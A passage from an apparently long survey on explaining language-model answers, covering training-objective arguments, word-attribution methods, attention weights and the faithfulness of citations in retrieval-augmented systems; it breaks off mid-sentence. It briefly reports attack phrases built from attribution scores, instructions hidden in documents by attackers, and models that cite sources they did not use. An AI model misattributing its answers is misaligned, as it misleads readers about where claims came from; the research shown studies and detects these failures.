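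When the researchers changed the probability of the answer but kept the cipher the same, GPT-4's accuracy changed. This gives them good grounds for saying that GPT-4 did worse on the improbable sentences because they were improbable. That explains more than most general descriptions do, and the researchers predicted the result from the training objective.

Showing that the objective is responsible is harder, because they did not train a comparison model with a different objective. People who solve ciphers also guess at plausible sentences, though nobody trained them to predict internet text. The comparison with o1 helps a little, but OpenAI has not published exactly how o1 works, so several things may have changed at once. Separating the possible causes takes more careful work. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), for example, attributes a failure to next-token prediction itself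 and not to the transformer architecture, which other critics had blamed. The developer's one-sentence description mentions both the objective and the architecture but gives no way to choose between them.

The experiments also don't show how the training objective leads to errors. McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability might have influenced o1 as it wrote its text, or as it chose between several lines of reasoning, if it favours those with more plausible answers. Both explanations are consistent with everything they measured. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to isolate a model's built-in preferences by asking it to find the shift in strings of random letters. No shift is better supported than any other, so a consistent preference for some of them must come from the model. This would measure the preference directly,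 but it would not show how the network produces it.

McCoy and colleagues can explain why GPT-4 was more likely to make a mistake with a shift of 12, and why the mistake was a fluent English sentence. But nothing in the training objective explains why that sentence mentioned the apocalypse, because thousands of other fluent sentences would have fitted their account just as well.

### How little the objective settles

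Developers choose the training objective but not how the network meets it, which limits what anyone can infer from the objective about a particular answer.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a language model might represent the world even though developers train it only to predict words. They agree with sceptics that pre-training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent anything, but representing the world might be an efficient way to predict words. A network that has to predict the text of a physics textbook would benefit from some internal grasp of physics. It would also benefit from memorising passages or from a large collection of crude rules of thumb. The training objective rewards all of these to the extent that they improve predictions.

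Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small network on modular addition, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. At first the network memorised the examples, so it scored 100% on those it had seen but poorly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data it had acquired a general method and did well on new sums too, and it then lost the memorised answers. The architecture and objective stayed the same throughout. The developer's description of them would have been equally true before and after the change, even though the explanation of why the network gave a particular answer was completely different.

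A model with the same architecture and objective could also reach "8" by either route, with or without the spider.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) make a similar point in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*. They imagine two systems, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, but the first is good at naming pitchers of the 1970s and bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. Next-token prediction alone does not clearly explain why.

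A defender of general descriptions could easily reply that one system learned from text about baseball and the other from text about baking, which is still a fact about training. The example shows that the objective alone does not explain the difference, but a description that also covers the training data would. Grzankowski and colleagues prefer to say that the models have learned networks of associations between tokens. This is probably true, but it is as general as the phrase they want to replace, because a model with such a network could also have printed "6".

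Differences between models with similar training are harder to explain this way. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studies patterns in the text that models generate, and answers the objection that such patterns are unsurprising because language models only produce plausible continuations. It replies that one cannot work out from the next-token objective what specific shape a pattern will take, why it depends on how the researchers elicit the text, or why three differently trained models diverge. People who raise the objection are treating a result as obvious when nobody could have derived it from the objective beforehand. McCoy and colleagues avoid this problem because they stated their predictions before running the tests.

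### What the redescription fallacy does and does not show

People often use the developer's description to argue that a model lacks some ability, for example that it can't reason because it only predicts the next token. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, the mistake of concluding that a system cannot model a cognitive capacity simply because someone can describe its operations in less abstract terms.

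The argument that a system cannot reason because it only predicts tokens assumes that nothing that only predicts tokens can reason. A critic might be able to establish such a premise for some abilities, but would need evidence about what these systems can do. Millière and Buckner compare the argument without that premise to saying that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. A similar argument would show that brains cannot think because they are collections of firing neurons.

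The fallacy is a fault in one kind of inference, though people sometimes read more into it. It doesn't show that language models can reason. A piano can produce noise as well as music, and one has to listen to find out which. Millière and Buckner take seriously the possibility that a model merely retrieves stored text. They recall the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, known as Blockhead, which converses like a person because its programmers have written a reply to every possible remark. They treat the idea that a language model is a Blockhead as a hypothesis to test, and they think the evidence counts against it.

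The fallacy also does not make "it predicts the next token" false, or prevent anyone from deriving limits from a system's design. A critic who proved that a network with a fixed number of layers cannot perform a certain calculation in one pass would supply the missing premise. McCoy and colleagues do not commit the fallacy either. They claim that some tasks are harder for language models than others, explicitly deny saying that models cannot do them, and support the claim with experiments.

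In the second part of their work, Millière and Buckner extend the point from abilities to explanations. They argue that debates about how a model produces its outputs are about causal mechanisms, and that redescribing the model in terms of token prediction or matrix multiplication cannot settle them. The same is true of descriptions that flatter the model. Someone who says that the model printed "8" because it learned to reason from human writing is using a general fact about training to make a claim about one answer, and has no more evidence for that claim than someone who says the model was only predicting a token.

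Grzankowski and colleagues observe that a critic who calls a language model a mere token predictor could go further and call it a mere number cruncher, though hardly anyone does. People accept "token predictor" as the better description because developers optimised the numbers for predicting tokens. But developers then optimise the model again for answering questions, so by the same reasoning it is a question-answerer too. They compare it to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its manufacturer started redesigning it for children. This is a good argument about what a language model is for, but it doesn't explain what causes any given answer.

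### The complete trace

If the developer's sentence is too general, one could instead report every calculation the network made on the input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation. For a network f that turns an input x into an output y, this list of calculations is the trace of f(x). It amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y, and anyone who has the weights can produce it for any answer.

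A model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions per token. Someone who read one of these every second would need more than four thousand years to get through the calculations for a single token. Even a reader who finished would learn only that certain numbers led to others and finally to a high score for "8". The trace would not show what the model would answer if the question said "makes honey" instead of "spins webs". Running the network on the changed question would produce a second trace that differed from the first in billions of places, with nothing to indicate which differences mattered.

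Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the straightforward explanation is true but think it is usually not a good one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. They link understanding to compression, in that someone who understands a set of observations can put them in a shorter form and use it to recover the observations or predict new ones. They add that shortness isn't enough, since turning a document into a zip file doesn't help anyone understand it. The developer's sentence is very short, but nobody can use it to predict whether a model will print "8" or "6".

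Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that merely leads to the same outputs as the model from one that also matches its internal activations at each layer, a stricter standard they call explanatory faithfulness. The complete trace meets this standard perfectly because it consists of those activations. So an explanation can be entirely faithful without helping the reader understand the answer. Gilpin and colleagues' trade-off between completeness and intelligibility has the same consequence.

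One might object that this is a fact about readers, not about the trace. Lillicrap and Kording mention that a future superhuman intelligence might understand networks that people never will. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the best explanation depends on what concepts the reader already has and what the reader wants to do with it. If they are right, there is no single correct level of detail. A description that only identified the "spider" state and showed that the network used it would be incomplete, but better than the full list for most human purposes.

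### Which questions a general description can answer

Whether the developer's description explains "an answer" depends on what someone wants to know about the answer. For the examples used so far, the results are mixed:

| Question | Does a description of the architecture and training answer it? |
|---|---|
| Why can the model answer questions at all? | Yes. An untrained network prints random tokens. |
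| Why does one model know baseball and another know baking? | Yes, if the description covers the training text. |
| Why did GPT-4 decode improbable sentences less often? | Largely. The objective predicts the pattern, and experiments found it. |
| Why "8" rather than a paragraph about spiders? | In part. The tuning matters, but so does the prompt. |
| Why "8" rather than "6"? | Only by adding that the training text gives spiders eight legs, and not if the model is wrong. |
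| Did the model identify the spider first? | No. Both routes fit the same description. |

The questions near the top are about what a model tends to do, and a developer can often answer them without looking inside the network. Those near the bottom are about what happened on one occasion. A general description can still help answer these if a test shows that it applies, as the reworded clue did for Ferrucci's account of why Watson answered "Toronto".

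The difference is especially clear with errors. Chen and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o was unusually erratic with a shift of 10. When they examined its work, they found that it often misplaced the letters "s" and "t" in the alphabet. No one could have worked that out from a description of transformers, and even this finding doesn't explain why it was those two letters. In another condition, they told o3-mini to choose a strategy before solving each problem, and its accuracy at the highest setting fell from 98.4% to 24.6%. They attribute the fall to answers in the wrong format, but someone who knew only how OpenAI had trained the model might have concluded that it had become worse at decoding.

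## Identifying which words of the question produced the answer

The simplest form of attribution is to delete a word from the question, run the model again and score the word by how far the probability of the original answer falls. This does not require decoding the network's activations.

### Sharing the credit between words

Suppose a user shortens the spider question to "animal webs legs" and the model answers "8" with a probability of 90%. A researcher then runs the model on every combination of the three words, with these invented results:

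| Words left in the question | Probability of "8" |
|---|---|
| none | 0% |
| animal | 0% |
| webs | 6% |
| legs | 12% |
| animal, webs | 6% |
| animal, legs | 18% |
| webs, legs | 84% |
| animal, webs, legs | 90% |

Deleting "legs" from the full question lowers the probability by 84 percentage points, deleting "webs" lowers it by 72, and deleting "animal" lowers it by 6. These scores add up to 162, although the three words together raised the probability by only 90. The total is too high because most of the effect of "webs" and "legs" comes from having both words in the question, and deleting either one removes that shared effect, so it is counted twice.

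The Shapley value avoids this double counting. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's gains among its members. For a question, the method starts with no words, adds them one at a time and notes how much each addition raises the probability. What a word adds depends on which words are already there, so its score is the average over every possible order:

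φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S of words that leaves out word i

Here n is the number of words, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the probability of the answer when only those words remain. The fraction is the share of orders in which the words in S, and no others, come before word i. With three words, it is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both of the other words, and 1/6 when S contains just one of them. For "legs", the four possible sets are no words, "animal", "webs", and both:

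φ = 1/3 × (12 − 0) + 1/6 × (18 − 0) + 1/6 × (84 − 6) + 1/3 × (90 − 6) = 4 + 3 + 13 + 28 = 48

The same calculation gives 39 for "webs" and 3 for "animal", and the three scores add up to exactly 90.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented SHAP, which explains a model's output as a sum of scores, one for each word. They proved that it is the only such method with three properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the full question and its output with no words. Second, an absent word scores zero. Third, if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every combination of words, its score does not fall.

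The proof does not define what it means to remove a word. Lundberg and Lee average the model's output over the values the missing part of the input might have had. Others delete the word or replace it with a meaningless filler token. Few people ask "Animal legs" as a question, so the 18% in the table might partly reflect how the model handles odd text.

### Estimating the scores with fewer runs

Three words require eight runs of the model, and each additional word doubles that number. The full spider sentence has eleven words, so it would require 2,048 runs.

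*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which uses a random sample of the combinations. LIME deletes random words from the text, runs the model on each altered version, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to versions closer to the original. This sum is a local surrogate, meaning that it should behave like the model near this text, and its weights are the words' scores. Lundberg and Lee later showed that LIME yields Shapley values if it gives the most influence to very small and very large combinations. Because the sample is random, LIME's scores are uncertain, a problem that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines.

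Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that classified online posts as being about atheism or Christianity. The program was right 94% of the time on posts outside its training data, so accuracy alone would not have revealed that it relied partly on words unrelated to religion. For one post, the words LIME scored highest included "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

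Integrated gradients uses calculus instead of deletion. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one input number changed slightly. The gradient at the actual input can mislead, because an output that has already reached its maximum no longer responds to small changes, even if the input is entirely responsible for it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore start from a blank input x′, move to the real input x in small steps, and add up the gradients along the way:

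IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the blank input to 1 at the real one. The scores also add up to the total change in the output between those two inputs, and 20 to 300 runs of the model are enough to approximate them. Calculating the scores requires access to the network's weights, but the word-deletion method only requires querying the model and seeing its probabilities.

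The two approaches can disagree even on a simple function, such as one that Sundararajan and colleagues consider, which outputs the smaller of two numbers. If the inputs go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that ended at 1, because it was always the smaller. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that researchers have since found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is unique, and they offer four other sets of conditions that do single it out. These conditions give a reader reason to prefer its scores only if the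 reader has reason to prefer the conditions themselves.

### Systems that ignored most of the question

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) used integrated gradients, an attribution method, to expose serious faults in three systems that answered questions about images, tables and passages of text. When asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", the image system correctly answered "very". The attribution scores showed that this answer depended on only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks". The system still answered "very" when the researchers changed "symmetrical" to "spherical", and when they asked how fast the bricks were speaking.

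The image system kept more than half of its accuracy when the researchers deleted every word except "color" from every question in the test set. With no question, it kept about 44% of its accuracy, because it could often guess the answer from the picture.

The researchers then used the scores to design attacks. They wrote phrases that added nothing to the meaning of a question but contained words with high scores, and put them in front of the questions:

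| System | Original accuracy | With phrases built from high-scoring words | With control phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 61.1% | 19% | 46.9% |
| Tables | 33.5% | 3.3% | 27.1% |

One of the attack phrases was "in not a lot of words". The controls, such as "tell me" and "please answer", used words with low scores but also caused some drop, so the choice of words doesn't explain all of the drop in the attack column. On images, simply adding a phrase might account for about a third of it. The remaining difference is large and is good evidence that the scores had identified words the systems depended on.

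The table system also gave right answers for bad reasons. Asked which nation had earned the most gold medals, it chose the first row of the table, which was correct only because the table was sorted by medals. On altered versions of the tables, its accuracy fell to 23%. For the system that read passages, the scores helped predict which misleading sentences would fool it. Misleading sentences that lacked an important noun or adjective from the question failed to fool it 63% of the time, compared with 40% for the others.

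Mudrakarta and colleagues treated the scores as a hypothesis about what the system relied on, and tested it by changing the questions. This method is still useful, although the systems they studied are long obsolete and their faults are weak evidence about current models.

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention seemed to offer a shortcut because its weights already record how much the network draws on each position, so a developer could highlight the words with the highest weights without further calculation.

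In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) added an attention layer to recurrent networks, a design common before transformers, and compared the attention weights with the effect of deleting each word. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, agreement averaged 0.16 for questions about CNN news articles and about 0.3 for film reviews. Deletion and gradients usually agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

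Jain and Wallace also shuffled the weights among the words, and the prediction often barely changed. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the output almost the same. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the network gave the same probability that the review was negative. The two words cannot both have been mainly responsible, so Jain and Wallace concluded that highlighting either would be misleading.

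In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the comparison with deletion but not the experiments with altered weights. They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing them by hand for one text at a time does not produce a model that anyone could have trained. They ran four tests of their own.

"Attention is not not Explanation" reports a test in which every word was given equal attention weight. On a set of news articles, the network's score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, where 1 is perfect. A network that hardly needs attention will perform about as well when its weights are shuffled, so such datasets cannot show whether attention explains the answers. The paper also reports training the same network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. On some of the medical records,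 they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's altered weights no longer looked unusual.

Another test copied the attention weights into a simpler network that processed each word separately. For film reviews, this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with weights from the original network. A final test trained complete networks to make the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible. This worked, but the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found, and the simpler network's film-review score fell to 0.700 when it used these weights.

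Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention weights contain information about which words matter in general. They did not show that a high weight on "waste" made the network call this review negative, and they say their results should give pause to anyone looking for the one faithful explanation. Jain and Wallace's main warning about faithfulness therefore stands. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith found that multiplying attention weights by their gradients ranked words better than the weights alone.

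Jain and Wallace suspect that attention agrees poorly with gradients because the network mixes information from different words before it applies attention. The numbers at the position of "waste" may therefore reflect every other word in the review. In simpler networks that process each word separately, the agreement was much better, at about 0.65 instead of 0.37 for film reviews. A transformer mixes words at every layer, so there is even less reason to treat its later attention weights as scores for words.

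### What a set of scores can hide

Highlights can also look right when they have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took networks that classify images and replaced their learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. A method that explains what a network has learned should then produce a different picture. The plain gradient passed this test, but guided backpropagation, a popular method, continued to highlight much the same parts of the image. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained network.

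Integrated gradients had a mixed result. After the researchers had randomised much of the network, the outline of a bird remained visible, but the pattern of positive and negative scores had changed almost immediately, which someone judging by eye could have missed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. Both tests used images, so the results may not apply to text, but they are a good reason not to trust highlights just because they look sensible.

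A more general problem is that very different models can have the same scores, so a user can't tell from the scores which model they have. In the invented example, "legs" scored 48, "webs" 39 and "animal" 3. A second model in which each word adds that many points to the probability of "8", whatever the other words are, would have identical Shapley values. But deleting "legs" would lower that probability to 6% in the first model and only to 42% in the second.

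In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods whose scores add up to the change in the output and which treat independent contributions separately, including SHAP and integrated gradients. They proved that, for any reasonably flexible class of models, these scores can be no better than random guessing for predicting how the output would respond to a change in the input. A positive score does not guarantee that increasing a feature raises the output, and a feature with a score of zero may still have an effect. They cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers had taken a score of zero to mean that a rule for admitting patients had no effect.

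The theorem concerns whether a method is guaranteed to work for every model in the class, so a method that fails on some strange models might still work on ordinary ones. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this possibility with experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images, where the methods also failed on average. Their proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, so it does not directly cover words that are either present or absent, although the two invented models show that the same ambiguity can arise with words.

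They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly, for example by deleting "legs" to see what happens without it. Another response is to score words in groups. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring features separately can fail even for very simple functions when the features are correlated, and that scoring them in groups can avoid the failure. Sun describes methods that score pairs of words, which could reveal that "webs" and "legs" jointly affect the answer. But the eleven-word spider sentence has 55 pairs, so the explanation is harder to read.

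### Rudin's case for replacing the model

Cynthia Rudin thinks that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining complex models and use interpretable ones instead. She argues that if a simplified account agreed with the model on every input, it could replace the model. An account that cannot replace the model must therefore be wrong on some inputs, and a judge or doctor may not know whether it is wrong about the case at hand. As Wiegreffe and Pinter summarise her position, an interpretable model lets people see directly how inputs relate to outputs, as the coefficients of a linear regression do.

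Two years before Rudin first published this argument, Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that an explanation usually can't be completely faithful unless it describes the entire model. They aimed only for an account that is accurate near one input, and proposed measuring its error there and showing it to the user. This partly answers Rudin, since an account can be right about one case even if it is wrong about others. Gilpin and colleagues also accept simplified descriptions, but consider it unethical to use them to build trust if users cannot understand their limits.

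Rudin's argument applies best to methods like LIME, which substitute a simpler model for the real one. It does not apply to a plain report that deleting "webs" lowered the probability from 90% to 18%. That report is true, though it covers only one change.

Rudin's proposal is most practical where a small model can do the job, as it might in scoring loan applications. Even there, someone has to test whether a supposedly interpretable model really is interpretable, as Jacovi and Goldberg warn. No interpretable model performs nearly as well as a large language model on open-ended questions. This limits what the proposal can achieve but does not refute it, because a hospital or court can also decide not to use the language model.

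### Large language models and long inputs

People now give language models whole reports to read, which makes exact Shapley values impossible to compute. For a 1,000-word document, the number of word combinations has 302 digits. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, describes two alternatives. One estimates the scores from a sample of combinations, as Lundberg and Lee did. The other, FastSHAP, trains a second network to predict the scores, which is fast, but someone has to check that network's accuracy.

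Some methods score fewer, larger pieces of text. *Shapley in Context* (2026) analyses the sections of company reports that list business risks. These sections average 13.5 pages but have only about five headings, so scoring the headings takes 32 combinations. The reader learns which heading mattered but not which sentence under it. *TracLLM* (2025) also scores groups of texts within a long input.

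Language models add a further difficulty because the same prompt can produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (2025) compares several remedies. Reusing the first answer to each combination of words preserves the mathematical guarantees but makes the model look more consistent than it is. Averaging over repeated runs gives steadier scores, but they may no longer add up to the total. Examining only a few neighbouring words at a time is faster but also gives up some of the guarantees.

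It is hard to check whether the scores these methods give to words are right. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, used cases where part of the correct result is known in advance. They gave models passages containing false statements, for example that the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara. A model that answers "Newport" is relying on what it learned in training, while one that answers "Ankara" must have used the passage. A good method should therefore give the passage's words higher scores when the model answers "Ankara".

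Researchers tested four methods on five models. Deleting words one at a time removed about 20% of the uncertainty over whether a model had used the passage or its memory. Integrated gradients and attention weights each removed about 9%. MechLight, the researchers' own method, finds the part of the network's attention that most favours the given answer over its rival, then highlights the words that part draws on. It removed about 17% on this test and was the most consistent method overall.

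Integrated gradients and attention had scored well on the usual erasure tests of faithfulness. Passing those tests evidently does not show that a method can identify the source of an answer.

All four methods did worse as the passages grew longer. When Sun and colleagues supplied two long passages, deletion and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, and attention and MechLight the earlier one. Swapping the passages did not remove the bias. They also examined cases in which a model had copied its answer from the passage but the top five words did not include that answer. In these cases, the methods had sometimes highlighted "The" or punctuation marks, and sometimes question words such as "What".

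The largest model in these tests had about 7 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, so the error rates may be different for those models. The methods also explained only the first token of a short answer. A model that reasons at length before answering computes its final answer from the question and from thousands of tokens it has written. Sun and colleagues suggest scoring the input separately for each step of the reasoning, which would multiply the computation again.

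## Tracing an answer to documents and training data

Many products search the web or a private collection of documents before they answer, then print numbered citations in the reply. If such a product answers "8" and cites a page about spiders, most readers will assume the 8 came from that page. The model may instead have learned the number in training, and the reply could look the same.

### How citations get into an answer

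In the usual design, called retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages related to the question and the system adds them to the model's prompt. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to add citations to the answer. Some systems write the answer first and then look for documents that support it, so their citations can't show where the answer came from. Other systems tell the model to write the citation markers itself. The model predicts these markers just as it predicts the rest of the answer, and nothing forces it to name the passage it relied on.

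A citation is correct if the cited document supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues call it faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the claim. Anyone who can read the document can check whether it supports the claim, but finding out whether the model used it takes an experiment.

They illustrate the difference with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" In all four of their cases, the model learned in training that the capital is Berlin and answers "Berlin" with a citation.

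| Case | Does the cited document say that Berlin is the capital? | Did the model use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful citation | Yes | Yes |
| Citation of related context | No, only that Bonn no longer is | Yes |
| Correct but unfaithful citation | Yes | No, it answered from memory |
| Incorrect citation | No, the documents mention only Bonn | No |

A reader can't tell the faithful citation from the correct but unfaithful one, because the answer, the marker and the document are identical in both. Wallat and colleagues call the unfaithful version post-rationalisation, meaning that the model answers from memory and then finds a document that agrees. The document about Bonn did influence the answer, so the citation correctly reports a cause, but it doesn't meet their definition of a faithful citation because the document doesn't support the claim.

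### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere had trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave it real users' questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then took a phrase for which the model had cited a source, added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again.

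One question was who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*. Command R+ named Carl Weathers and cited two documents. The researchers then added the actor's name to the end of an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and included the article among the passages. The model gave the same answer but also cited the Nixon article.

The counts include only cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the document came from an unrelated question, 57% (273 of 476) when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% (290 of 525) when the model had cited it for some other statement.

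Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the 57% is the proportion of planted documents that the model mistakenly cited. The experiment did not measure what proportion of its ordinary citations the model attached after the fact.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and added a control without the planted words. In one example, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers copied four words of this answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead, even though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

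When the planted words were in documents that the model had not cited before, it cited those documents in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. The control rate was zero. The choice of model may explain part of the gap between these figures and 57%, but so may the citation format. Command R+ cited three documents per statement on average, so it could add another, whereas Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the planted document had to replace the original.

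They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. The reward didn't depend on which passage an agent cited, so the training did not encourage faithful citation.

Both experiments show that a model may choose its citations by matching words, but they are weaker evidence of where the answer came from. The answer might have come from the article about Ledger even though the marker pointed to the cartoon. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the planted words were in the cited document, so the model could have been following the instruction to answer from the passages.

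### Changing the facts in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where an answer came from. They replaced a date or other number in all the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the answer kept the original value, they counted it as coming from memory, as Sun and colleagues did in their test with false passages.

Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967 when the passages dated the first iPhone to that year. But when they gave 1866 as a date for the Seljuk Empire, it answered from memory that the empire began in 1037, and cited two passages that now contradicted it. The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% in the smallest Qwen model to 13.3% in one with 14 billion weights, and reached 15.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. In the four largest models, between 89% and 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same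 share as for answers from the passages.

These rates depend heavily on how far the new dates were from the original ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. A model that rejects an absurd date might still have relied on the passage when the date was right. The test therefore partly measures how strongly a model resists false evidence, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge.

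When a passage and the model's memory agree, either might have been enough to produce the answer, so the model's knowledge of a fact doesn't show that it answered from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could give 220 of the answers without any passages, but when given altered passages, it followed them in 191 of those cases.

Abbas and colleagues also ran programs that automatically check whether a passage supports a claim. These programs did no better than chance at identifying which answers the model had given from memory. The researchers think this was bound to happen, because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That argument is good for ordinary passages, but in this experiment the cited passages contradicted the answers, and an accurate checker should have detected the contradiction.

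van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the decision to cite inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran simple questions with a relevant document and again with an irrelevant one, then copied activations between the two runs to see which ones affected the citation. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the question and the document. By amplifying the parts of the network involved, they got the model to add more than 90% of the citations it had missed, with almost no effect on its answers. At least for simple questions in this model, citing seems to be partly separate from answering.

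### Audits of commercial products

Auditors of commercial products usually check only whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim. According to Abbas and colleagues, a 2023 study of search engines that write answers found that citations fully supported only about half of the engines' sentences. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports newer results for products that search at length and write long reports. On DRBench, a set of 100 research tasks from 2025, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 set of tasks taken from real use of the answer engine Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The two tests use different tasks and scoring, so DRACO's lower figure doesn't mean citations got worse.

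Medical references are less reliable. For *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five graders ran 350 queries about orthopaedic guidelines and checked the 2,736 references that ChatGPT-5 gave. It made up 195 of them (7.1%), and 1,350 (49.3%) had no errors. The rest had at least one wrong detail, most often the identification number in PubMed, a database of medical papers. For 28 of the 350 queries, the whole list of references was correct.

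Some chatbots give no sources unless the user asks. *Trust, truth and transparency*, a comparison of nine chatbots on surgical information, found this to be true of ChatGPT-5, Grok 3 and two versions of DeepSeek. All nine supplied references on request.

None of these figures measures whether a product used the sources it cited. An outside auditor can open a cited page but usually can't change what a commercial product retrieves and run the question again, as Abbas and colleagues did with open models.

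### Deleting sentences at random

Instead of trusting the model's own citations, a researcher can measure which parts of the retrieved text affected the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, take a similar approach to LIME but delete sentences instead of words. ContextCite removes random selections of sentences from the retrieved documents, computes how probable the model's original answer is each time, and fits a linear model to the results:

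log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here p is the probability of the original answer, and vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if ContextCite has deleted it. The constant b is the prediction with every sentence deleted, and the weight wᵢ is sentence i's score. Since the left side is the logarithm of the odds, including a sentence with a weight of 3 multiplies the odds of the answer by about 20.

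An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting method, LASSO, sets most of the weights to zero, which keeps the number of runs low. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, ContextCite needed only 32 runs to score 98 sentences. Two of the sentences accounted for most of the effect, and the effect of deleting both was about equal to the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone.

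ContextCite can find sources that a support checker would miss. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, nothing in the documents supports that answer, but deleting the misread sentence should still make the answer less probable. ContextCite can also find instructions to the model that an attacker has hidden in a document. In tests where such instructions changed the answer, it gave them the highest score more than 95% of the time.

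A linear fit works less well when sources duplicate each other. Suppose two documents both say that Berlin is the capital, and either is enough for the model to answer. The fit would give each document half the credit and predict that deleting one would make the answer less likely, when it would change nothing.

The same difficulty arises when a document repeats something the model has memorized. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected that if a model answered from memory, ContextCite would attribute the answer to none of the documents. When Abbas and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, its scores predicted whether an answer came from memory or from the passages no better than chance. They tested only one model, but the result suggests that how much a passage raises an answer's probability is a poor guide to whether the answer came from it.

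### Estimating the influence of a training example

If an answer did come from memory, someone might ask which training texts were responsible. The obvious test is to remove a text, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for every text would be impossibly expensive. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the formula as

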